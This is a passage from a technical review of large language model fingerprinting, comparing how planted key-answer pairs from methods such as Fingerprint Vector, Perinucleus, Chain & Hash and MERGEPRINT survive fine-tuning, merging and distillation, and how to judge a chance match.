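Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fingerprint Vector*, had already proposed copying a fingerprint in this way, but with full-parameter training. They plant the pair in a base model with weights $\theta$, which gives $\theta_{FP}$, and subtract:

$$\tau = \theta_{FP} - \theta.$$

The difference $\tau$ is the fingerprint vector. They then add it to a derived model with weights $\theta'$:

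$$\theta'_{FP} = \theta' + \lambda \tau.$$

The number $\lambda$ controls the strength and is normally 1. In their tests on WizardMath, success rose as $\lambda$ increased from 0.1 to 1. The vector has one number for each model parameter, so for LLaMA2 7B it takes up about 13 gigabytes in 16-bit form, compared with about 40 megabytes for a rank-8 LoRA adapter.

The method works only if the two models have matching shapes and a common origin. For LLaMA2, the hedgehog fingerprint had a success rate of 87.5% in the base model, or seven correct answers if there were eight keys. The derivatives gave:

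| LLaMA2 derivative | Hedgehog keys | Under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Five models that the authors fine-tuned themselves | 87.5% each | 100% each |
| Vicuna | 100% | 100% |
| WizardMath | 87.5% | 100% |
| Tulu 2 | 62.5% | 100% |

Both fingerprints also reached 100% on derivatives of Mistral, LLaMA3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models can reason at length before answering, and the fingerprint worked with this reasoning mode on or off.

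A short calculation shows why copying works so well. If fine-tuning changed the base model by $\delta$, then $\theta' = \theta + \delta$. With $\lambda = 1$, adding the vector gives

$$\theta + \delta + \tau = \theta_{FP} + \delta.$$

These are the weights one would get by applying the derivative's changes to the fingerprinted base model. Copying therefore succeeds when the fingerprint's changes and the derivative's changes don't interfere with each other.

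But fine-tuning the fingerprinted model itself could produce a different $\delta$, because the training would start from different weights. Results with under-trained tokens suggest that this matters. Fingerprints using these tokens worked every time when copied into models already trained on Alpaca, Dolly or ShareGPT. When Xu, Liu and colleagues planted them in WizardMath and Mistral-Instruct and then trained those models on the same three sources, the success rate fell to zero. The two tests used different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, if the fingerprint makes ordinary answers slightly worse, later training would tend to undo it, which training done beforehand could not do.

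Copying one fingerprint into many products also makes it harder to keep secret. A user who gets a clean and a marked copy of one product can calculate $\tau$ and subtract it from all the others. The publisher could make a separate fingerprint for each product, but would then have to repeat the training that copying was meant to avoid. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) might avoid this retraining by generating fingerprint weights from text.

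### Do the results conflict?

WizardMath, a mathematics model derived from LLaMA2 7B, appears in both papers on copying, so it is the best model for comparing them. These are the success rates for the hedgehog keys after two passes of LoRA training on small datasets. The fingerprint was either planted in WizardMath itself ("direct") or planted in LLaMA2 and then copied over ("copied").

| Later training data | LoRA, direct | LoRA, copied | Full-parameter, direct (LoRA-FP paper) | Full-parameter, direct (*Fingerprint Vector*) | Full-parameter, copied |
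|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 10,000 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Alpaca, 3,000 | 0% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| ShareGPT, 6,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 37.5% |
| ShareGPT, 3,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Dolly, 10,000 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The LoRA-FP paper claims "greater robustness" than direct planting, but the table supports this only for direct planting with LoRA. Direct full-parameter planting did at least as well as the copied adapter on all six datasets.

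The advantage of copying also disappears on Mistral-Instruct, where the directly planted LoRA fingerprint equalled or beat the copied one on every dataset. After training on 10,000 Dolly examples, for instance, 80% of the directly planted keys worked, compared with 60% of the copied ones.

These results conflict much less with *EverTracer* and *CTCC* than they first appear to. All three papers report 0% for a LoRA fingerprint planted directly in a LLaMA2 model and much better results for Mistral. The results are also consistent with the 2024 finding that LoRA fingerprints are easier to erase than full-parameter ones.

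The copied adapter is harder to reconcile with the rest. Xu, Yan and colleagues trained it on the same LLaMA2 7B in which the *EverTracer* and *CTCC* fingerprints vanished, yet it survived quite well inside WizardMath. Their settings differed in several ways:

| | *CTCC* | LoRA-FP |
|---|---|---|
| Model that received the later training | LLaMA2 7B | WizardMath 7B |
| Passes through the fingerprint data | 12 | 30 |
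| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Rank | 8 | not stated |
| Number of keys, judging by the scores | 8 | 10 |
| Later training on Dolly | 15,000 examples, twice | up to 10,000 examples, twice |
| Later training on Alpaca | 52,000 examples, once | up to 10,000 examples, twice |

Longer planting and lighter later training would both help the LoRA-FP adapter, but they can't explain why a LoRA fingerprint planted directly in WizardMath disappeared under the same later training. WizardMath had already been fine-tuned, so it may have needed only a small change to learn the pairs, and a small change may be easier to erase. Comparing the sizes of the two $BA$ corrections would test this. Training the same adapter further in LLaMA2 7B and, separately, in WizardMath, with identical data, would also help.

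The two columns for direct full-parameter planting contradict each other, and the type of training can't explain why. After fine-tuning on ShareGPT, one paper reports 0% and the other 100%, for the same model, the same kind of keys and what both describe as default LoRA settings. ShareGPT consists of long conversations with several turns, which Xu, Liu and colleagues think gives a stronger training signal. That might explain why ShareGPT is the hardest test, but not why the two results differ. The likely cause is some difference in how the two teams planted the fingerprint.

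For fingerprints that use under-trained tokens, LoRA planting lasted longer than full-parameter planting in WizardMath, the reverse of the usual pattern. After later training, none of the fingerprints planted with full-parameter training still worked, but up to 55% of those planted directly with LoRA did, as did up to 70% of those planted with the copied adapter. For both LoRA methods, twice as many keys survived training on 10,000 Dolly examples as on 3,000. More training on the same kind of data should not normally restore a fingerprint, so the results may vary a good deal from run to run. Neither paper reports how much they vary.

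A publisher choosing between the methods can't rely on a single success rate for LoRA. The evidence favours full-parameter planting for the hedgehog keys in LLaMA2 models, while LoRA fingerprints seem to persist fairly well in Mistral. Before release, a publisher would be sensible to plant the fingerprint in the model it intends to release, train several copies further on different data, and test those copies.

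#### The damage also varies

LoRA is also supposed to do less harm to the model. In *CTCC*'s tests, the LoRA version of the hedgehog fingerprint changed average scores only slightly. LLaMA2's fell from 53.6 to 53.0 and LLaMA3's from 57.4 to 57.0, while Mistral's rose from 57.1 to 58.3. The paper nevertheless describes the two drops as "notable performance degradation".

The *Fingerprint Vector* results are far worse for one model. Average scores on ten ordinary tests were:

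| Model | No fingerprint | Full-parameter, direct | Full-parameter, copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 49.9 | 49.1 | 51.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 59.3 | 42.9 | 42.6 |

Mistral-Instruct lost more than 16 points whether the fingerprint was copied in or planted directly. On the three parts of ANLI, a reasoning test with three possible answers, the copied fingerprint lowered its scores from 44–48% to 33–34%, about what guessing would give. Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude that copying does no more damage than direct planting, which is roughly true here, though few publishers would want to release either version of the model.

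The damage also affects how we should read the persistence results. The copied fingerprint in Mistral-Instruct kept at least 87.5% of its keys after every later dataset, more than direct planting kept on ShareGPT. But a model this badly damaged might also give the planted answer to many other prompts. Without a test on prompts that closely resemble the keys, the high success rate may partly reflect a very loose trigger.

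Full-parameter training doesn't always damage the model, since the repaired 2024 recipe slightly improved the Mistral base model's average scores. The damage in Mistral-Instruct more likely comes from the particular settings, or from planting the fingerprint in a model that already followed instructions well and so had more of that ability to lose.

### Writing the answer into selected weights

Full-parameter training and LoRA both change the model through many small updates. Knowledge editing instead selects a few weight matrices and calculates much of the change directly. Researchers developed it to correct single facts, such as the name of a country's president, without retraining the whole model. Planting a fingerprint pair is a similar task, because the publisher wants one new response to one prompt. *CTCC* cites *PREE* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) as a fingerprint that uses knowledge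 editing.

A common form of editing treats a matrix in one of the model's layers as a lookup table. When the model reads the key, the matrix receives a vector $k$ and returns $Wk$. The editor first finds a vector $v$ that would lead the later layers to produce the planted answer. The smallest change to $W$ that makes it return $v$ is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

Multiplying by $k$ confirms that $W'k = v$. The change is a column times a row, so it has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA correction. Unlike LoRA, the editor calculates the change in one step once $k$ and $v$ are known.

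Here is an example with two numbers per vector. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, $k = (2, 0)$ and the wanted output is $v = (2, 3)$. The formula gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Input vector | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the key | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| (0, 1), unrelated to the key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1), partly similar to the key | (1, 1) | (1, 2.5) |

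The edit affects each input in proportion to its vector's overlap with $k$, so it has no effect on inputs whose vectors are at right angles to $k$. Even a precise edit can therefore respond to inputs other than the intended trigger. If the model represents two strings of gibberish by similar vectors, an edit made for one will also affect the other. Practical editing methods reduce these side effects by accounting for the vectors that ordinary text produces, but they can't separate two inputs whose vectors are nearly the same at the edited layer.

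The same algebra gives an idea of when later training will erase an edited fingerprint. If training adds $\Delta$ to the matrix, the output for the key becomes

$$(W' + \Delta)k = v + \Delta k.$$

The harm done here depends on the size of $\Delta k$, so a large $\Delta$ can leave the answer intact, and a small one can ruin it by acting mainly on $k$. Ten keys give ten such vectors, which span a small subspace of the thousands of dimensions. The fingerprint depends more on how training changes the matrix within that subspace than on how far the weights move overall. Training can also change earlier layers, so that the key no longer produces the same $k$, or later layers, so that $v$ no longer leads to "hedgehog". Editing only a few matrices limits what the publisher changes, but it doesn't protect the fingerprint from changes elsewhere in the model.

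## How planted answers hold up to further training

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights to fit new data and, as a side effect, usually makes the planted answer a little less likely when someone enters the key. The fingerprint keeps working until some other answer becomes more likely than the planted one.

This applies to fingerprints that the released model must reproduce on its own, so it does not cover the F-Adapter's perfect record on 51 user models in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. In that test, nearly all of the model that answers is the publisher's own copy.

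### Forgetting as a loss of margin

A model gives every candidate token a score. Let $z_y$ be the planted answer's score and $z_r$ the score of its strongest rival. The margin is the difference between them:

$$m = z_y - z_r.$$

If these were the only two candidates, the softmax function would give the planted answer a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

Suppose a publisher plants two keys, and later training lowers both margins by 2:

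| | Margin after planting | Probability | Margin after later training | Probability | Top answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key A | 4 | 98% | 2 | 88% | planted answer |
| Key B | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% | rival |

Both keys gave the planted answer at first, and each planted answer's lead over its rival shrank by the same amount. Only key B's answer fell below its rival, so the success rate at temperature 0 fell from 100% to 50%. A further loss of slightly more than 2 would put key A's answer below its rival too, and the rate would fall to zero. The success rate can therefore stay at 100% through a good deal of training and then drop sharply.

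Key B's answer still appears about once in four attempts if the service samples at temperature 1. When an answer has several tokens, each has its own margin over rival tokens, and the answer fails at the first token that a rival overtakes.

How much margin a key loses depends on the later data. If training moves the weights by a small step $\eta$ against the gradient of its loss $L$, the margin changes by about

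$$\Delta m \approx -\eta \, \nabla m \cdot \nabla L.$$

Further training reduces the planted answer's margin over other answers when the weight changes that support the planted answer would make the new data less likely. This tends to happen when the new data contains prompts that resemble the key (the prompt that triggers the planted answer) but have ordinary answers. When fitting the new data requires unrelated weight changes, the fingerprint hardly changes.

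Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, found evidence that the starting margin matters. Immediately after planting, the pairs that the model would later forget already had lower probabilities than the pairs it would keep. Before planting, the two groups had looked much the same. A publisher therefore can't easily pick durable pairs in advance, but can plant a large number and then check which ones have the highest probabilities.

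### Sensible but uncommon answers

Nasery and colleagues wanted to plant thousands of pairs, since a company that learns a key during a dispute can block it, and each test may use up some keys. They compared three designs in Llama-3.1-8B, usually with keys of 16 tokens and answers of one token:

- Random pairs have a jumble of tokens as the key and a random token as the answer.
- English-random pairs have a natural English sentence as the key but still a random answer.
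- Perinucleus pairs have a natural English key and an answer that makes sense but is uncommon.

Each English key is a sentence that the instruction-following version of Llama wrote when asked for one starting with a word from the 10,000 most common in English. One such key is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". In an English-random example with a longer answer, the answer to a very similar key is a sentence about Le Corbusier's architecture. In the Perinucleus version, the answer begins "as enzymes in the body".

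The name comes from the part of a cell just outside the nucleus. In text generation, the nucleus is the group of likely tokens that the top-p filter keeps. Perinucleus sampling picks an answer just outside that group:

1. Enter the key into the original model and get a probability for every possible next token.
2. Sort the tokens from most to least likely.
3. Add up the probabilities from the top until they reach a threshold $t$. These tokens are the nucleus.
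4. Pick one of the next $k$ tokens at random and make it the planted answer.
5. For a longer answer, let the model continue from that token in its usual way.

The experiments used $t = 0.8$ and $k = 3$. With invented probabilities for the protein sentence, the choice would look like this:

| Next token | Probability | Running total | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 70% | 70% | nucleus |
| within | 12% | 82% | nucleus |
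| as | 5% | 87% | candidate |
| for | 3% | 90% | candidate |
| throughout | 2% | 92% | candidate |
| all others | 8% | 100% | not used |

With a threshold of 0.8, the planted answer can't have started with a probability above 20%. The average was 1.4%, which is still much higher than for a random token. If the usual continuation has a probability of 70%, an answer at 1.4% starts with a margin of about −4. A random token might have a probability of one in ten million, which gives a margin of about −16. To reach a margin of 4, training has to add 8 for the answer at 1.4% and 20 for the random token, and the larger increase changes the rest of the model more.

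Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 pairs at various thresholds and averaged the model's scores on six standard tests. The average stayed fairly flat up to a threshold of 0.9, then dropped sharply. Choosing from 10 tokens instead of 3 made little difference, but choosing from many more, which is close to picking a token at random, hurt the model's performance.

#### What survived Alpaca

They then trained the fingerprinted models on Alpaca, with two passes through the data, and counted the keys for which the planted token was still the model's top choice. These are the results for 1,024 pairs with English keys:

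| Answers | Regularization | Average test score | Pairs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | no | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The choice of answer has the largest effect on whether a fingerprint survives further training. Without regularization, the survival rate was 57 percentage points higher for Perinucleus pairs than for English-random pairs, and the model trained on Perinucleus pairs also did much better on ordinary tests.

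Regularization here has two parts. First, a quarter of the training examples are text that the original model wrote, which serves the same purpose as the regularization samples in the 2024 recipe. Second, after every training step, the program averages the new weights with the original ones, with the originals counting for 75%. If a step moves a weight from its original value of 1.00 to 1.08, the averaging brings it back to 1.02.

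Pulling the weights towards their original values protects the model's normal behaviour, but it also limits the margin the planted answers can build up. For Perinucleus pairs, it raised the average test score by 3.1 points and lowered survival by about 20 percentage points. For English-random pairs, the score rose by 12.3 points, but survival fell by more than three quarters. Their planted answers started furthest behind, so the pull plausibly left many of them barely ahead of rival answers.

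The survival figure counts every pair the publisher tried to plant, so it may include some English-random pairs that the model never learned. This matters less for Perinucleus pairs, about 99% of which worked in a separate test with no later training.

The lower survival rate is easier to accept when a publisher has many pairs. At 77%, about 790 of the 1,024 pairs still work, so the better model is probably worth the loss. A publisher with ten pairs and a strict threshold would have more reason to skip the regularization.

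Random keys survived better than English-random ones but less well than Perinucleus pairs, and they hurt the model least. Nasery and colleagues think that training on Alpaca, which consists of normal instructions, has little effect on how the model handles gibberish. But a company can easily filter out gibberish prompts, so the team preferred English keys despite the extra difficulty.

In another experiment, which changed the starting probability more gently, Nasery and colleagues had smaller Llama models choose the Perinucleus answers and then planted those answers in an 8-billion-parameter model. The typical starting probability fell from about 0.6% for the large model's own answers to 0.4% for answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.2% for answers from a 1-billion-parameter one. Quality stayed the same, but fewer pairs survived. The result fits the margin account well because the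 keys were still natural English and the answers still sensible.

#### Rehearsing the later training

A publisher can also prepare the fingerprint for later training by simulating that training while planting the answers. In an extension that Nasery and colleagues call meta-learning, the program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on unrelated data and checks how well the copy still gives the planted answers. It then uses both models' errors to update the original, aiming to make the planted answers likely both before and after a user's fine-tuning.

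Survival rose from 97.1% to 99.3% for 1,024 unregularized pairs, which means Alpaca training erased about 7 pairs instead of 30. The average test score also rose slightly, from 58.0 to 58.7. The method takes more computing time, and this test left little room for improvement. It might be more useful for pairs that start with smaller margins.

### More pairs, more data and different data

When Nasery and colleagues planted 8,192 Perinucleus pairs with regularization, over 60% of them, or more than 4,900, survived. This share was lower than with 1,024 pairs, but many more pairs survived.

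The lower share also fits the margin account. As the number of pairs grows, regularization keeps the model close to the original, so the average probability of a planted answer falls. More planted answers are then only slightly more probable than a competing answer, so the same later training erases a larger share of the planted answers.

Model size has no clear effect. Survival in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was close to 50% with 8,192 pairs, but with 1,024 pairs the smaller models did better than the 8-billion-parameter one. By contrast, *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that nearly all of its generated fingerprints survived in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, while a model with half a billion parameters lost a few. The test used only ten fingerprinted versions of each model, all of which had worked perfectly at first. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with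 a true failure rate of about a quarter, so the difference between sizes may be due to chance.

The amount of later data has a clearer effect. When Nasery and colleagues varied the number of Alpaca examples, survival fell almost logarithmically, so each doubling of the data lowered survival by roughly the same number of percentage points. The thousandth example therefore matters much more than the fifty-thousandth.

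The kind of data can matter more than the amount. MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems, is four times the size of Alpaca, but training on it erased fewer Perinucleus pairs. It also erased fewer when both datasets had about 50,000 examples. Nasery and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems are less similar than Alpaca's examples to the keys, which are everyday English sentences. This would make the two gradients in the formula above less related. If they are right, a publisher should avoid keys that resemble the work users are likely to train the model for.

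### Chain & Hash after medical training

Chain & Hash, by Russinovich and colleagues, also uses either random or natural keys, but only ten of them. Each random key consists of ten tokens from the vocabulary, and each natural key is a plausible but unusual question. The answers are short phrases such as "Absolutely" or "Without a doubt". To make the fingerprint more robust, the publisher trains the model on each key with random tokens before and after it, and in the prompt formats of several model families.

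The base version of Llama-3-8B was trained first on Alpaca, for general instruction-following skills, and then on about 100,000 medical dialogues. The instruction-following version already had those skills, so it was trained only on the medical dialogues. Each training run made three passes over its dataset.

The paper estimates how many trials a tester would need for a 99% chance of getting two different correct answers, but it doesn't report how many keys survived. A trial must be a pass through all the keys, since one trial can be enough to get two answers. The paper also tests seven system prompts, which are standing instructions from whoever runs the model, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate.

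| Model and later training | Keys | Trials, no system prompt | Trials, worst system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Alpaca | random | 1 | 2 |
| Base, Alpaca | natural | 2 | 270 |
| Base, Alpaca then medical | random | 2 | 6 |
| Base, Alpaca then medical | natural | 3 | 35 |
| Instruction-following, medical | random | 25 | 8 |
| Instruction-following, medical | natural | 1 | 2 |

Random keys did better in the base model, and natural keys did better in the instruction-following one. Russinovich and colleagues conclude that random keys are more robust to fine-tuning, but the last two rows show the opposite. They also write that medical training after Alpaca often maintains or strengthens the fingerprint, but the number of trials rose in 15 of the 16 combinations of key type and system prompt. The exception was the worst case, which improved from 270 trials to 24.

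The larger trial counts indicate fingerprints that have become much weaker. If all ten keys are equally weak, needing 25 trials means that each gives its planted answer only about 3% of the time. At temperature 0, the model would give none of them. Repeated sampling can still recover these answers, but it also gives an unrelated model more chances to match by accident. Russinovich and colleagues assume an accidental match rate of one in a thousand per question. At that rate, an unrelated model would have about a 2% chance of passing within 25 trials and roughly a 70% chance within 270. Results of six trials or fewer are much better evidence that a fingerprint has survived.

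The base-model results also assume that the tester can adjust the prompt format, since fine-tuning changed the format the model expected. Russinovich and colleagues allowed this adjustment, but the tester did not know the exact format used in training.

### Tokens that later data rarely contains

Cai and colleagues tried to avoid any overlap between the fingerprint and later training data. They built a single key-answer pair from under-trained tokens, with 11 to 15 in the key and five in the answer. They found these tokens using the matrix that scores each possible next token. Vocabulary entries that never occur in training have similar rows in this matrix, so other tokens with rows like these have probably had little training too. The publisher trains the model on the pair for 30 passes.

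The fingerprint in Llama 2 7B Chat survived separate training on each of these datasets:

| Later training data | Passes | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3 | survived |
| Dolly, 15,000 instructions | 3 | survived |
| ShareGPT, 100,000 conversations | 1 | survived |
| Aya, 200,000 multilingual examples | 1 | survived |

Aya is the most interesting case because text in many languages is more likely to contain tokens that are rare in English. Cai and colleagues write that the fingerprint also lasted in Vicuna and AmberChat, but they don't mention Gemma, the fourth model they fingerprinted.

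With only one pair, each test could only pass or fail, so the four passes don't show how much margin was left. In the *Fingerprint Vector* tests described earlier, full-parameter fingerprints made of under-trained tokens disappeared from two other models, WizardMath and Mistral-Instruct, after much less training. Rare tokens may reduce the effect of later data on the fingerprint, but they don't guarantee that it starts with a safe margin.

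### When other researchers repeat the tests

Several of these methods look much weaker in other researchers' experiments. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) planted the 2024 and Perinucleus fingerprints in three instruction-following models. They then trained each model on Alpaca, Dolly or a mathematics dataset, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights.

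For the 2024 method they used eight keys and counted a verification as successful if one key worked. They repeated each verification five times. Despite this lenient rule, most attempts failed:

| Later training | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, LoRA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca, all weights | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Dolly, LoRA | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Dolly, all weights | 20% | 20% | 100% |
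| Mathematics, LoRA | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Mathematics, all weights | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The twelve models in the repaired full-parameter tests of 2024 had done far better, but those tests started from base models. Instruction-following models already have strong tendencies in how they respond to strange messages, which may be harder to override. Still, 20% of verifications succeeded, and a publisher who kept trying would have found some trace of the fingerprint in eight of the eighteen cases.

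The Perinucleus results were worse. Verification with 1,024 pairs failed every time in 17 of the 18 cases and succeeded every time in the remaining case. This is hard to reconcile with the 77–97% survival that Nasery and colleagues measured.

One explanation is that the fingerprints in the retest were weak from the start. In Qwen2.5 3B, the Perinucleus verification failed when Gloaguen and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, and when they added a system prompt that told the model to acknowledge the user's question. Neither change involves training, so a fingerprint that can't survive them was probably close to failing before any further training.

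Sun and colleagues used LoRA to plant their own version of the Perinucleus fingerprint in the same Qwen model. The model recalled only 67% of the pairs before any later training, and 2 of the 1,024 pairs after 4-bit rounding.

#### Six methods and four datasets

Sun and colleagues compared their method, PROSE, with five other fingerprints, including Perinucleus. In PROSE, the publisher chooses a subject, such as mathematics, and trains the model to end its solutions with sentences that have certain grammatical and logical structures, rather than to give fixed answers. A detector then checks the answers to 100 new mathematics questions and must find these structures in at least 22.

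The fingerprinted Qwen model then received LoRA training on one of four datasets. The table gives the number of successful answers for the five methods that count them:

| Later training data | 2024 method, 8 keys | Perinucleus, 1,024 keys | Chain & Hash, 10 keys | CTCC, 95 conversations | PROSE, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0 | 0 | 1 | 95 | 99 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0 | 3 | 95 | 87 |
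| Dolly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 95 | 98 |
| French conversations | 1 | 0 | 6 | 95 | 99 |
| Needed for a match | 1 | about 400 | 2 | 22 | 22 |

Whether a fingerprint passes can depend as much on the rule for a match as on the fingerprint itself. After further training on Dolly, the 2024 method and Chain & Hash each had one key that still worked. The 2024 method passed, but Chain & Hash failed because it requires two. Sun and colleagues also asked each Chain & Hash question only once, although the method allows repeated trials. CTCC and PROSE passed every time.

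Another problem with the Perinucleus comparison is that Sun and colleagues took the keys from the first 1,024 instructions in Dolly, which was also one of the later training sets. Training on Dolly could therefore include the same prompts with their ordinary answers, which is close to the worst case for any planted pair. This overlap doesn't explain the zeros on the other three datasets, though the weak planting might.

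*CTCC*'s perfect result is more surprising, because *CTCC* had reported that only 41% of its triggers survived training on Alpaca when the fingerprint was planted in LLaMA2 with LoRA. Sun and colleagues used a different model and a higher LoRA rank, 32 instead of 8. They also gave *CTCC* 1,416 training updates, compared with 400 for the 2024 method, so the comparison doesn't settle whether *CTCC*'s varied conversational examples or the extra updates made the difference.

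PROSE kept most of its signal, and the loss was largest after mathematics training, which overlaps with the subject it uses. A model can also lose most of a habit that appears in almost every answer on a subject and still pass, because the detector needs only 22 answers out of 100 to show the habit.

The sixth method, from Gloaguen and colleagues, takes this further by training the model to favour certain tokens slightly whenever it writes about a chosen subject or in a chosen language. Even a small preference can be detected across 1,000 replies of 200 tokens each. If 25% of the tokens would be favoured ones by chance, a share of 26% would be about ten standard errors too high. Further training can therefore weaken the preference a lot before the test misses it, whereas a planted answer no longer appears at temperature 0 once another answer becomes more likely.

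Gloaguen and colleagues detected this signal after every kind of later training they tried. They placed it in French text, and it survived even training on French conversations. Sun and colleagues placed a version of it in mathematics text and could still detect it after further training on the Dolly dataset, but not after training on the other three datasets they tried. They also had trouble planting it with their first choice of training data.

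Each of these papers reports excellent results for its own method and mostly poor ones for competing methods. *KinGuard* (2026) follows the same pattern, reporting that two passes of LoRA training erased Chain & Hash. Researchers usually know their own method best and tune it most carefully, so a failed reimplementation is weak evidence that the original fails. But it shows that the published recipes are fragile. A publisher who follows one may well end up with a fingerprint that works on release day but has almost no margin against further training.

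### Merging with other models

A user can also change a model without training it. In merging, someone combines the weights of several models with a common base, often to get the skills of all of them. With base weights $\theta_b$ and models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, a simple merge is

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i (\theta_i - \theta_b),$$

where the shares $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. If only one of the models has the fingerprint, merging shrinks the fingerprint's weight changes to that model's share.

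Suppose a planted answer has a margin of −4 in the base model and 5 in the fingerprinted one, that the other models are no friendlier to it than the base, and that the margin changes in a straight line between them. At a share of $\alpha$, the margin is then

$$-4 + 9\alpha,$$

so the answer loses its lead when the share drops below about 44%. Real models aren't this simple, but Nasery and colleagues found a similar pattern. They merged a model containing 1,024 Perinucleus pairs with either the instruction-following Llama or the original base model:

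| Share of the fingerprinted model | Pairs that survived, merged with instruction-following model | Pairs that survived, merged with base model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| 70% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| 50% | 61.1% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 4.9% |

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2025), in *MERGEPRINT*, designed a fingerprint for this situation. Their method simulates a merge during planting, much as meta-learning simulates later fine-tuning. At each step, the program builds a temporary model that contains only a small share $\alpha$ of the publisher's changes:

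$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta_b + \alpha(\theta_o - \theta_b).$$

The program tests the planted answer on the temporary model but uses the errors to adjust the publisher's weights, $\theta_o$. At the chosen setting, $\alpha = 0.1$, the model must still give the planted answer when nine tenths of the changes are gone. In the straight-line example, this would require a margin of more than 36 in the publisher's model.

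Such a strong push could easily damage the model, so Yamabe and colleagues first search for a key that already makes the answer fairly likely. They start with random characters and repeatedly swap tokens, while checking that the answer doesn't also become likely under the base model.

 That search takes less than two minutes, and the planting that follows needs only 18 updates.

In one test, the answer "transformer" was planted in WizardMath, which was then merged with LLaMA2 Chat by eight methods. The fingerprint could still be found when WizardMath's share was as low as 10%, while the 2024 fingerprint had nearly disappeared at 50%. It also survived most merges of up to seven models, except when Swallow, a LLaMA2 model with extensive further training on Japanese text, was added using a merging method that discards small weight changes.

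The large margin seems to help with ordinary fine-tuning too. After training on Alpaca, the model gave the planted answer in every sample, compared with 34% for the 2024 method. The test covered only one key and one dataset, but the result is what we would expect if both kinds of change reduce the same margin.

### Distillation, heavier training and reinforcement learning

Distillation is much harder for a planted answer to survive, and Yamabe and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem. Ordinary prompts don't produce the planted answer, so it never appears in the new model's training data.

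Sun and colleagues tested distillation by training new models on 1,000 answers from each fingerprinted Qwen model. They varied the share of mathematics questions from zero to 80%, and all five rival methods failed at every level. PROSE failed when there were no mathematics questions, but its structures appeared in 57 of 100 test answers when there were 50, and in 93 when there were 800. The new model can learn these structures because they are part of the normal answers that the distiller collects, whereas a secret key and its answer would appear there only by accident.

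Planted answers are largely untested against much heavier training on new text. The Alpaca and medical training in the Chain & Hash experiments, among the longest covered here, used about 456,000 examples, counting repeats. At a generous 500 tokens per example, that is about 230 million tokens. Llemma, which descends from LLaMA2 by way of Code Llama, received about 700 billion tokens of further training (500 billion for Code Llama and 200 billion for Llemma itself), about 3,000 times as many as in those experiments. Nobody has checked whether the roughly logarithmic decline that Nasery and colleagues measured on Alpaca continues over the almost twelve more doublings needed to cover that gap.

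None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Gloaguen and colleagues test only simple fine-tuning, although they note that other techniques exist. The margin account doesn't give a clear prediction for reinforcement learning, because the keys probably won't appear among the training prompts, which should help the planted answers survive, but a long run can still change the model a lot. This is a serious gap in the evidence, since many developers now use reinforcement learning to turn a base model into a product.

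All these results also concern users who aren't trying to remove the fingerprint. A deliberate attempt may remove a fingerprint that would survive ordinary training.

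## What a matching answer proves

Suppose a publisher enters its secret keys into a stranger's model, and some of the planted answers come back. The publisher would like to conclude that this suspect model descends from its own release. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. A model that doesn't descend from the release would be very unlikely to give these answers.
2. The publisher fixed the keys and answers before seeing how the suspect responds.
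3. The publisher didn't plant the fingerprint later, in a model that somebody else had made.

A question like "What is the capital of France?" fails on the first premise because unrelated models share public knowledge, as *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out. The default keys from the published 2024 script aren't really secret, so they and the word "hedgehog" could end up in the training data of a model unrelated to the publisher.

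### The arithmetic of a chance match

Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model has a chance of one in 1,000 of giving the planted answer to any one key. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least $m$ matches among ten keys is

$$P(X \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{10} \binom{10}{j} (0.001)^j (0.999)^{10-j}.$$

| Matches required out of ten | Chance that an unrelated model passes |
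|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The rule requires two matches, so an unrelated model would pass about once in 22,000 tests. Four matches would occur by chance about twice in ten billion tests. The first full-parameter recipe of 2024 averaged about four working keys out of ten, which on these assumptions is still very strong evidence.

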